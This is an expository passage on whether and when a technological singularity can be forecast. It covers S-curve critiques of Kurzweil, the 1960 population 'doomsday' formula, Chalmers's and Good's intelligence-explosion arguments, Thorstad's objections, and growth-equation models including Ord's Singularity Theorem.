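Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, supplied much of the historical data in Kurzweil's 2005 book and became one of its most persistent critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis argued that nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially, and that what looks like an exponential is the lower part of an S-curve. He answered Kurzweil's argument about successive technologies by pointing out that a chain of small S-curves can add up to a large S-curve as easily as to an exponential. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and Italians built their railways in three waves, before each series levelled off.

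S-curves have sometimes produced accurate forecasts. Modis fitted one to the share of American deaths caused by AIDS, using data up to 1988, when many people feared that the disease would keep spreading exponentially. He forecast that the share would level off at 2.3 percent in the 1990s, and it did.

Modis also tried to estimate how much growth remains when a trend still looks exponential. An S-curve falls about 15 percent below its matching exponential once it has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, so a trend that shows no bend probably has at least a sevenfold increase to come. He then argued that the remaining increase can't be much larger than that, because a process that has achieved less than a tenth of its potential is still too small to affect society seriously.

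His own example of Moore's law contradicts that last step, because a growing technology can change the world long before it nears its ceiling. By his account, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from the early 1970s until he wrote. Computers were plainly affecting society by 1990, and the number of transistors then doubled eleven times by 2012, a 2,000-fold increase.

In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of internet use in the United States and concluded that it would stop at about 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini point out that it has since reached about 92 percent, though they add that Modis had called his figure notional rather than scientific. He also expected a new S-curve to begin after a decade or so of slow growth, which would explain the rise above 72 percent. But he criticizes Kurzweil for the same move, since adding another S-curve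 can always account for growth past a predicted ceiling.

Internet use should have suited his method, since the share of people online can't exceed 100 percent. Fisher and Severini accept S-curves for quantities with a natural maximum. They doubt that a forecaster can apply the curves to the whole history of technology, where nobody knows the maximum and anyone who fits an S-curve has already assumed the levelling-off that it should explain.

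Modis has criticized one of Kurzweil's charts more successfully. He had collected dates for 28 turning points in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used the data to show that such milestones come ever closer together. Modis calculated that, if the trend continued, the next five would occur in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Each gap is about half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2023. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reported that none of the five had appeared. An S-curve fitted to the same data put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078.

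A defender of Kurzweil could count modern AI as a milestone, but would still have to find four more. The data are also weak, as Modis concedes. He had supplied the dates for one of his source lists himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. He suggests that the milestones may crowd together only because people remember recent events better than distant ones. If so, the chart never showed acceleration. Its failure is weak evidence about the price of computing, however. Modis calls the milestone trend exponential, but only the amount of change per milestone grows exponentially. Plotted against time, the trend reaches infinity on a definite date, which Kurzweil's curve for computing never does.

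According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and Modis disagree only about how long the S-curves will take to level off. He had already accepted in 2001 that matter and energy set a limit, but he expected it to take effect only after this century. His reply is fair, and it means that their dispute depends on how high the limit is, which neither of them can determine from the data.

### The singularity due on 13 November 2026

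One famous growth formula has now reached its date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Their subject was the number of people on Earth, and the singularity in question is purely a finite-time singularity. They had gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this formula fitted them with a typical error of about 7 percent:

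N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. Since the exponent, 0.99, is almost 1, the curve is very nearly a hyperbola. The table compares the curve with rounded figures for the real population and shows how fast the population would have to grow to match the formula.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
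| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% a year |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 | infinite |

The formula was only about 12 percent off forty years after publication, but twenty years later it gave more than three times the actual figure.

The three researchers also proposed a reason for the growth. Animals that compete for limited food multiply more slowly as their numbers rise, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming natural dangers and may grow faster. The economist Michael Kremer later offered a more specific mechanism, which *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) explains. Each person has some small chance of inventing something useful, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and technology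 improves at twice the percentage rate. Better technology feeds more people, and the population grows until it reaches the new limit. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, which is the law of hyperbolic growth.

One objection is that people in Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia could not share inventions two thousand years ago. Korotayev and Malkov reply that most people lived in a connected belt across Eurasia and North Africa, where ploughs, wheels and iron-working spread from one society to the next, and that the isolated populations were too small to affect the total.

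Researchers disagree about when the real population left the curve, largely because they measure different things. Korotayev and Malkov date the start of the divergence to the 1960s. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) examines the percentage growth rate and finds that the formula describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well, and that a different pattern took over about six decades ago. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) uses population size and puts the break at about 2000. The table shows why both dates can be right. In 1980 the real population was still above the curve, so a chart of its size showed no slowdown. But its growth rate had peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and was falling, while the formula required it to keep rising.

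The growth rate fell because people began to have fewer children. In Kremer's mechanism, extra production leads to extra people, but that link weakened as countries grew richer. Modis argues that rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than have children. Inventors did not run out, food production did not collapse, and technology kept improving, but the improvement went into higher incomes instead of larger families.

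The formula could not have held until the predicted date in any case. It requires the population to double in about half the time remaining before that date, so from November 2024 it would have had to double within a year. Even if every woman alive had a baby in the same year, the population would grow by only about half. Yakovenko argues more generally that hyperbolic growth can't get much faster once its timescale is comparable with a human lifetime.

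Yakovenko refitted the curve to modern population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, then somewhat faster growth, and hyperbolic growth only from about 1700 to 2000. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The hyperbola for those three centuries reaches infinity in 2030, close to the date calculated in 1960. To describe the years since 2000, he replaced the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

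Yakovenko's new curve follows the data closely from 1700 to 2023, but it may already be failing. He gives the 2023 population as 8.06 billion. At the recent pace of roughly 70 million more people a year, the population would have passed his predicted maximum around the end of 2025.

Von Foerster and his colleagues never expected the population to become infinite. They chose 13 November because it was von Foerster's birthday, and their margin of error was five and a half years either way. They were arguing for population control and wanted birth rates to fall by about half. Korotayev and Malkov take the real prediction to be that a pattern many centuries old was about to end. The pattern did end within a few years, but it was already certain to end at some point. The formula set a deadline for the change but did not indicate that it would come six decades early, or that smaller families rather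 than famine would cause it.

### Whether forecasters pick dates they will live to see

Many people suspect that these dates reflect hope as much as data. The Maes-Garreau claim, named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, is that people who predict a technological transformation tend to place it just within their own lifetimes. The forecasts discussed so far allow a small test of this claim. One is by Henry Adams, who in 1909 extrapolated his law of accelerating progress to reach infinity by 2025.

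| Forecaster | Forecast made | Date given | Years ahead | Age the forecaster would reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | 2025 | 116 | 187 |
| Heinz von Foerster | 1960 | 2026 | 66 | 115 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | by 2023 | 30 | 79 |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | 40 | 97 |

Only Vinge clearly fits the claim. Adams and von Foerster chose dates they could not expect to live to see. Kurzweil's date lies beyond a normal lifespan but within the much longer one he expects medicine to give him, so he fits only if one accepts his own estimate of his lifespan.

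Four well-known forecasters are too few to settle the matter. A longer list would need careful handling, because most forecasters are middle-aged and look a few decades ahead, so many of their dates will fall within their lifetimes by coincidence. The better test is whether older forecasters give shorter waiting times than younger ones. Kurzweil's record is slight evidence against the claim, since he did not bring the date forward between 2005 and 2024, as he aged from 57 to 76. Even a forecaster with an obvious personal interest may be right, and Kurzweil's price data would be the same if he had no wish to live to 2045.

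### How much a close fit is worth

Other curves besides the population formula have fitted past data closely and still given a useless date. Korotayev and Malkov fitted a steeper relative of the hyperbola to estimates of world economic output from the year 1 to 1973. It accounted for 99.86 percent of the variation and went to infinity on 23 July 2005. A simple hyperbola accounted for 99.56 percent and went to infinity in 1987. Both fits would have looked excellent in 1973, but their dates were 18 years apart, and output did not become infinite on either one.

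Percentages like these are weaker evidence for a formula than they look. When a quantity stays small for many centuries and then shoots up, nearly all the variation comes from the last steep stretch, and many different formulas can fit that stretch. Their predictions differ only afterwards, where there are no data yet. Modis, for example, fitted one S-curve to population from 1900 to 2009 and found growth already levelling off. He fitted another to the years since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1,750 billion people by the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way. The 1960 formula also fails when extended backwards. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that it puts the first human being nearly 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

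The date at which a trend reaches infinity is particularly unreliable because it lies at the far end of the extrapolation, where small errors in the data have grown large. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* concludes that a reliable estimate is almost impossible. It also notes that the infinity disappears when a model advances in steps, as most real systems do. A population that grows one generation at a time can become enormous, but it is still finite after every step.

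The most recent example, which began partly as a joke, is *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, published by the programmer Cam Pedersen in February 2026. It gives the date as 18 July 2034 and includes a countdown. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to each of five measures of AI: scores on a test of general knowledge, the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major releases, the share of programmers' code written by an AI assistant, and the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour (abilities that appear in AI models unexpectedly).

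When Pedersen looked for the single date that best fitted all five measures, the fit kept improving as the date moved further into the future, because most of the data fitted a straight line and a hyperbola with a very distant date is almost straight. He therefore checked each measure for a date that fitted better than the dates around it. Only the count of papers had one, so his date comes from that measure alone. When a reader found errors in three of the test scores, Pedersen corrected them, and the date did not change.

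Pedersen acknowledges this and concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate and only human excitement about them is accelerating. The claim about excitement reasonably describes a surge in papers, but the claim about constant improvement does not follow from his data. He took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth. The test scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they could not have followed a hyperbola to infinity however fast the models were improving. The code-sharing measure had only two data points, which a straight line and a hyperbola can both fit exactly. His method also ignores every measure without a finite date, so any date it returns comes from whichever measure curves most sharply.

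Kurzweil's forecast avoids the worst of these problems. An exponential does not have to break down by a certain year, and he has far more data on the price of computing than Pedersen had on AI. But the population formula also had centuries of data and a plausible mechanism behind it, and it failed once the mechanism stopped working. A demographer in 1975 would have learned more about the future from falling birth rates than from how well the hyperbola fitted the previous two thousand years. Kurzweil's curve can be checked in a similar way, by watching whether each doubling still takes less time than the last, whether spending on computing keeps growing exponentially, and whether better computers still help people design their successors as much as they used to.

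## The view that it is a feedback process, predictable only under conditions

Kurzweil explains his curve by a feedback loop, in which people use better computers to design the next ones, but he takes his dates from the curve. Good and the writers who followed him start from the loop. For them the singularity is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design their own successors. Its date, if it has one, depends on how much each machine improves on the last and how long each new design takes.

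### Good's argument

Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in the step that makes the process repeat. He reasons that a machine more intelligent than people can design a machine better than the best one people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself. That machine can do the same, and so on, as long as each machine does what it is capable of.

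Von Neumann considered a related threshold in the late 1940s. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that he believed machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while above that level each machine can build a more capable one, and the process "can become explosive". He never defined complexity precisely, so he could not calculate the threshold.

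Even for a machine above such a threshold, "unquestionably" is too strong, because Good also needed a claim about the size of the improvements. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent, the successor designs one that is 5 percent more intelligent than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, yet none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first.

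### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers supplied that claim in a more careful version of the argument. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades of AI, and that AI++ will follow within decades of AI+. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters".

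For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Some philosophers object that no computer can do everything a brain does, and Chalmers replies that AI need not be a conventional computer. Others object that a simulated brain would have no real mind. He sets this aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

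The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproduction does not produce geniuses. Brain simulation may have the same drawback, because a more accurate copy would not be cleverer. Chalmers therefore needs a method that people can easily extend to produce more intelligent systems. He expected machine learning to be one, because developers can improve the algorithm and train it for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, which supports the premise. An opponent could still hold that intelligence has a maximum near the human level, or that people's ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly that point, but Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible.

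The third premise, Good's explosion, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next. Gains of 10 percent per generation would compound to a hundredfold increase after 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

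But the date also depends on how long each generation takes. At one generation a year, 49 generations take about half a century, and at one a week they take less than a year. Chalmers expects the shorter end because he thinks AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Chalmers restates the argument so that it does not need a single quantity called intelligence either. His version applies to any ability that helps a system build systems with more of the same ability, such as programming. Other abilities would grow only if they correlate with that one. He finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, so an explosion might be large in some respects and absent in others.

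The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++, and took "absent defeaters" to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". On that reading, the conclusion is only that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it, which is a nearly empty claim. In the published paper, Chalmers defines all three terms and limits defeaters to whatever prevents intelligent systems from using abilities they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Diminishing returns are not a defeater in this sense, because they would mean that the systems lacked the ability, and the argument would then fail.

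Chalmers admits that the line is blurry, because a shortage of resources could fall on either side of it. This matters for forecasting, because if shortages of energy or money count as defeaters, they could delay an explosion by decades without contradicting his conclusion. He considers motives the most likely defeaters. People might prevent the research, or AI+ systems might decide that creating successors was not in their interests. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

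### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he objects to the assumption that the growth of their intelligence will then accelerate and stay fast through several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. His example is a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

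One reason to expect slower growth is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held over that period only because companies greatly increased the labour and money they put into the research. Thorstad does not expect AI systems that do research to escape this problem, because the easiest discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

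Zhang and colleagues report that language models that revise their own answers stop improving after a few rounds, and that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve. But these feedback loops mostly leave the underlying model unchanged, so they are weak evidence about a loop in which each AI system helps build a new one.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Companies would still have to mine materials, build factories and generate power, and chips would still run into physical constraints such as overheating.

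Thorstad's remaining reason is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only roughly linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He adds that if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks, because players' ratings are on a logarithmic scale. But Thorstad is right that anyone who expects an explosion has to specify which measure will explode and why that measure matters.

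Thorstad also attacks Chalmers's thin support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had compared Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, with an average person, and wrote that a relatively small difference in design ability seemed to make the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that later gains will stay proportionate. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer, so the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence. The first reply is more damaging, because Chalmers could answer the second by basing his argument on design ability, although Thorstad doubts that Turing's computers had any design ability.

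In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) answer Thorstad and other critics by distinguishing a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend strong growth, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for it. Ord gives a reason to worry about growth that falls short of an explosion. If AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring what used to be a decade of progress, even though the basic shape of the curve would stay the same.

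Diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth include them. In those models, an explosion depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. Good and Chalmers made only verbal arguments, which can't settle whether it does.

### Solomonoff's four years

The simplest numerical model concerns a speed explosion, in which machines think ever faster without necessarily thinking any better. Chalmers distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, and either could happen without the other. Machines could keep getting faster while remaining no more intelligent than people, or each generation could be more intelligent than the last but still take ten years to design its successor.

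Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described the speed explosion in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI systems as capable as human engineers take over the work of designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months and the fourth takes three. The total is:

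2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so the model has a finite-time singularity. After ten doublings, the machines are about a thousand times as fast as they were at the start, and only about 34 hours remain. Chalmers points out that if each doubling in speed also came with a 10 percent gain in intelligence, both would pass every finite level within the four years. He accepts that the laws of physics would prevent this, but sees no reason to think that the human brain is anywhere near the limits those laws set.

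The model assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but under Moore's law each doubling has needed more work than the last. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to eight years. If each takes 1.9 times as much work, the total is 40 years. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, every doubling takes two years, and there is no singularity.

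### The returns exponent

Most recent models replace these separate doublings with a continuous equation. Let A be the capability of AI and A′ the rate at which it increases:

A′ = kA^r

The constant k sets the initial rate of improvement. The returns exponent r measures how strongly capability, A, affects further progress, since doubling A multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^r.

If r is less than 1, doubling capability less than doubles the rate of improvement, so percentage growth slows. With r = 0.5, for example, capability eventually rises with the square of time. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is greater than 1, there is a finite-time singularity.

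Recent estimates of r start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord writes its central equation as:

A′ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers make only 1.74 times as much progress. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of technology falls by 29 percent each time technology doubles.

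With a constant number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, so technology grows more slowly than an exponential. Jones explained the exponential growth of the past by the growing number of people available to do research. AI adds another source of researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and let C be the computing power available to run it. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, and the equation becomes:

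A′ = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the earlier equation with:

r = 1 + λ − β

A finite-time singularity occurs if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra AI labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r is 1.3 and growth is explosive despite diminishing returns on both counts. With β = 0.9, r would be 0.9 and percentage growth would slow.

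Some papers report the ratio λ/β instead of r. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to determine whether there is a singularity, but the ratio and the initial growth rate are not enough to determine its date. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and r is 1.3. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.25, the ratio is still 1.6 but r is 1.15, and the singularity would be twice as far away from the same initial growth rate.

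The assumption that L = CA is open to dispute. When Kirk-Giannini presented *Rebooting the singularity* on an online forum, a commenter objected that two copies of an AI system are less useful than two human researchers, who bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that if a company could copy an excellent engineer called Ava, it might do better than one that hired more people, because the supply of talent is limited and her copies could retrain. The commenter answered that a few copies might help, but a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots.

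The outcome could depend on which side of this disagreement is right. For example, if useful labour grew only with the square root of CA, r would be 1 + λ/2 − β. In the example with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, r would fall from 1.3 to 0.9.

Ord also notes that the equation describes an explosion in efficiency, with more and cheaper AI labour of the same quality. This makes it closer to Solomonoff's model than to Good's argument. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research to make themselves more intelligent.

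### How a small change in r moves the date

Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 50 percent a year, compounded continuously, so k = 0.5. When r is greater than 1, the quantity 1/A^(r−1) falls at the constant rate k(r − 1). It starts at 1 and reaches zero when A becomes infinite, so the waiting time is:

Years to the singularity = 1/(0.5(r − 1))

The table gives this waiting time for several values of r, and the time A takes to reach some large but finite levels.

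| r | Years to 10 times | Years to 1,000 times | Years to 1 million times | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.6 | 46 | 414 | never |
| 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 27.6 | never |
| 1.01 | 4.6 | 13.3 | 25.8 | 200 |
| 1.1 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 20 |
| 1.3 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Reducing r from 1.3 to 1.1 moves the singularity from less than seven years away to twenty. Reducing it to 1.01 adds another 180 years, and at 1 there is no singularity. Current estimates of r are far too imprecise to tell these cases apart.

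Early growth doesn't help much in estimating r. After two years, A is 2.72 if r is 1 and 2.87 if r is 1.1. Errors in measuring AI capability could easily hide this difference of less than 6 percent.

The dates for finite gains are less sensitive to r. A thousandfold gain takes 13 to 14 years whether r is 1 or 1.01, even though only one of these values produces a singularity. A forecaster therefore has a better chance of dating a thousandfold gain than the singularity.

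The worked forecast in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) has the same weakness. Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, and assumes that this doubles every 18 months and that the human brain is 100 times as powerful as a leading computer. In the model, people design AI until it catches up with them after about ten years. AI then takes over the design work with r = 2, and A becomes infinite 2.2 years later.

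The estimate for the brain hardly matters, because each further factor of ten adds less than five years. The exponent matters far more, since with the same growth rate at the handover but r = 1.1, the final stage would last about 22 years. Kendiukhov presents his figures only as an illustration. He notes that today's exponential growth is consistent with any of these laws, because the constant k can always be adjusted to fit. He hopes the handover will be gradual enough for people to see the new pattern of growth emerging before machines fully match them.

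### Faster than exponential without a singularity

A power of A is a convenient choice for these equations, but AI research need not follow one. Ord replaces it with any function f(A) that stays positive, so that A′ = f(A). At that speed a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times over the whole climb from the starting level, A₀, gives:

Time to infinity = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

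A singularity occurs if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. If f(A) is a power of A, the total is finite exactly when r is greater than 1.

The equation A′ = A log A, with A starting above 1, produces growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. The percentage growth rate is log A, which rises as A does. If y = log A, then y′ = A′/A = y, so y grows exponentially and A, which is e^y, grows double exponentially. This is the type of curve that Kurzweil prefers. Squaring the logarithm produces a singularity, because A′ = A(log A)² gives y′ = y², the law of hyperbolic growth.

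In the power-law model, A log A would fall between r = 1 and any value of r above 1. Ord suggests that real research might produce it if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit a little from one another's work. He adds that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily upset this balance.

Ord also gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent and so on. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. After two years it would be about three trillion times its starting value, but it would be finite at every date.

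### Growth in rounds

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, but developers have to design, build and test a system before it can help with the next one. Ord therefore also models capability in separate rounds. If A(n) is capability after n rounds, then:

A(n + 1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and f(A) = A². If A grows continuously at the rate f(A), it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If A instead increases by f(A) once per round, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Every value is finite, and if each round takes a year, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so there is no singularity. The same is true of any function f, however steep, as long as rounds cannot become shorter than some minimum length.

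The rounds themselves have to get shorter. The time that one round takes is its generation time, a term that Ord borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His main result, which he calls the Singularity Theorem, is that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
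- The gains in capability from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never exceed its starting level plus that total. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, every round finishes by a fixed date and capability passes every finite level before that date, so the model has a finite-time singularity.

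Solomonoff's model meets both conditions, because its generation times add up to four years and speed keeps doubling. The series of machines with gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent does not meet both, because its gains add up to a finite total. This would be true even if each machine designed its successor in a millisecond.

Generation times must also shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. If they take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, the total approaches about 1.6 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this difference to show that Solomonoff's model does not need speed to double with each generation. It is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first, but n times as fast is too slow. The hundredth generation, for example, would need to be 10,000 times as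 fast as the first.

Both conditions are necessary, so exceeding one by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, each round multiplies capability by 2^A, but there is no singularity because the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year and so on. The second loop does have a singularity, even though its rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to capability, because the time per round shrinks very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

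If both loops start at a capability of 1, the one without a singularity reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years. The one with a singularity gains about 2 in the same time and takes about a century to reach infinity. Whether a formula has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how much people should worry about the next few years.

Doubling time, which forecasters quote more often, can't replace generation time in the theorem. A loop that takes one month and doubles capability has the same doubling time as one that takes two months and quadruples it. If the gains per round grow fast enough, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without a singularity, even though every round still takes a year. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can become arbitrarily short, so he considers faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity much more likely than the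 standard equation suggests.

### What a forecaster can claim

Neither Good's argument nor Chalmers's contains a date, and both men based their predictions on other considerations. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In a 1996 article, Yudkowsky used hardware trends and a version of Solomonoff's series to predict a singularity by 2021, but he later marked the article as obsolete. Chalmers thought that finding the right algorithms was a bigger obstacle than hardware. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but considered it more likely than not before 2100.

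The equations allow only conditional forecasts. For example, a thousandfold gain takes about six years if AI does the research, growth starts at 50 percent a year, r stays at 1.3, and generation times shrink quickly enough for the continuous equation to be a good approximation. Each of these conditions can fail, so the forecast is less definite than a bare date, but it is more useful because people can check some of the conditions along the way.

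Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind are similarly cautious. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), they describe sustained hyperbolic growth as a strong assumption. They expect obstacles to bend any such growth into an S-curve well before it reaches infinity, but they say it is unknown when this would happen. They warn that uncertainty expands so quickly under exponential or hyperbolic growth that a median prediction may be of little use to decision-makers. They recommend measuring the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves.

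Ord would add generation time to those measurements and suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report it. The figure would have to cover both the slow and fast parts of the process. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but developers take months to design better ways of training a new model, and the next generation of chipmaking machines may take decades. A company that cut the time between new models from a year to six months and then to three would be following Solomonoff's series. If the time then stayed at three months, its models could still improve faster than exponentially, but they would no longer be approaching a finite-time singularity.

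## The view that what follows cannot be foreseen

An equation for the growth of AI capability may give a date for the singularity, but it does not describe what the improved machines would do. Vinge thought nobody could foresee this, and that the arrival of smarter-than-human minds would therefore be a prediction horizon.

### The story that nobody could write

Vinge came to this view as a writer. In 1966 he published a story about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence, and he thought the important story would be a sequel about the first amplified human. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of trying to write something similar. The magazine editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

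To describe what a character does next, a writer has to think of it first. A writer can make a character seem quick by spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, or make a detective seem brilliant by knowing the murderer from the start. But a writer cannot describe a plan that is better than any the writer can devise. The writer can only report that the character had such a plan and that it worked.

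In his 1993 essay, Vinge extended the problem to forecasting. Science-fiction writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do had met "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their strangest stories millions of years ahead, but now even an empire spanning the solar system seemed to belong to a time after humans. Forecasters face the same problem, because forecasts of wages, wars or inventions normally assume that people make the decisions. Once something more intelligent makes them, past human behaviour is a poor guide. Vinge concluded that people would have to discard their models.

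Vinge distinguished two ways of being smarter than a person. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that runs much faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which he illustrated by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever reach a human insight. The writer's tricks amount to extra thinking time, so they can imitate weak superhumanity but not the strong form, which Vinge thought was the better basis for guesses about the future.

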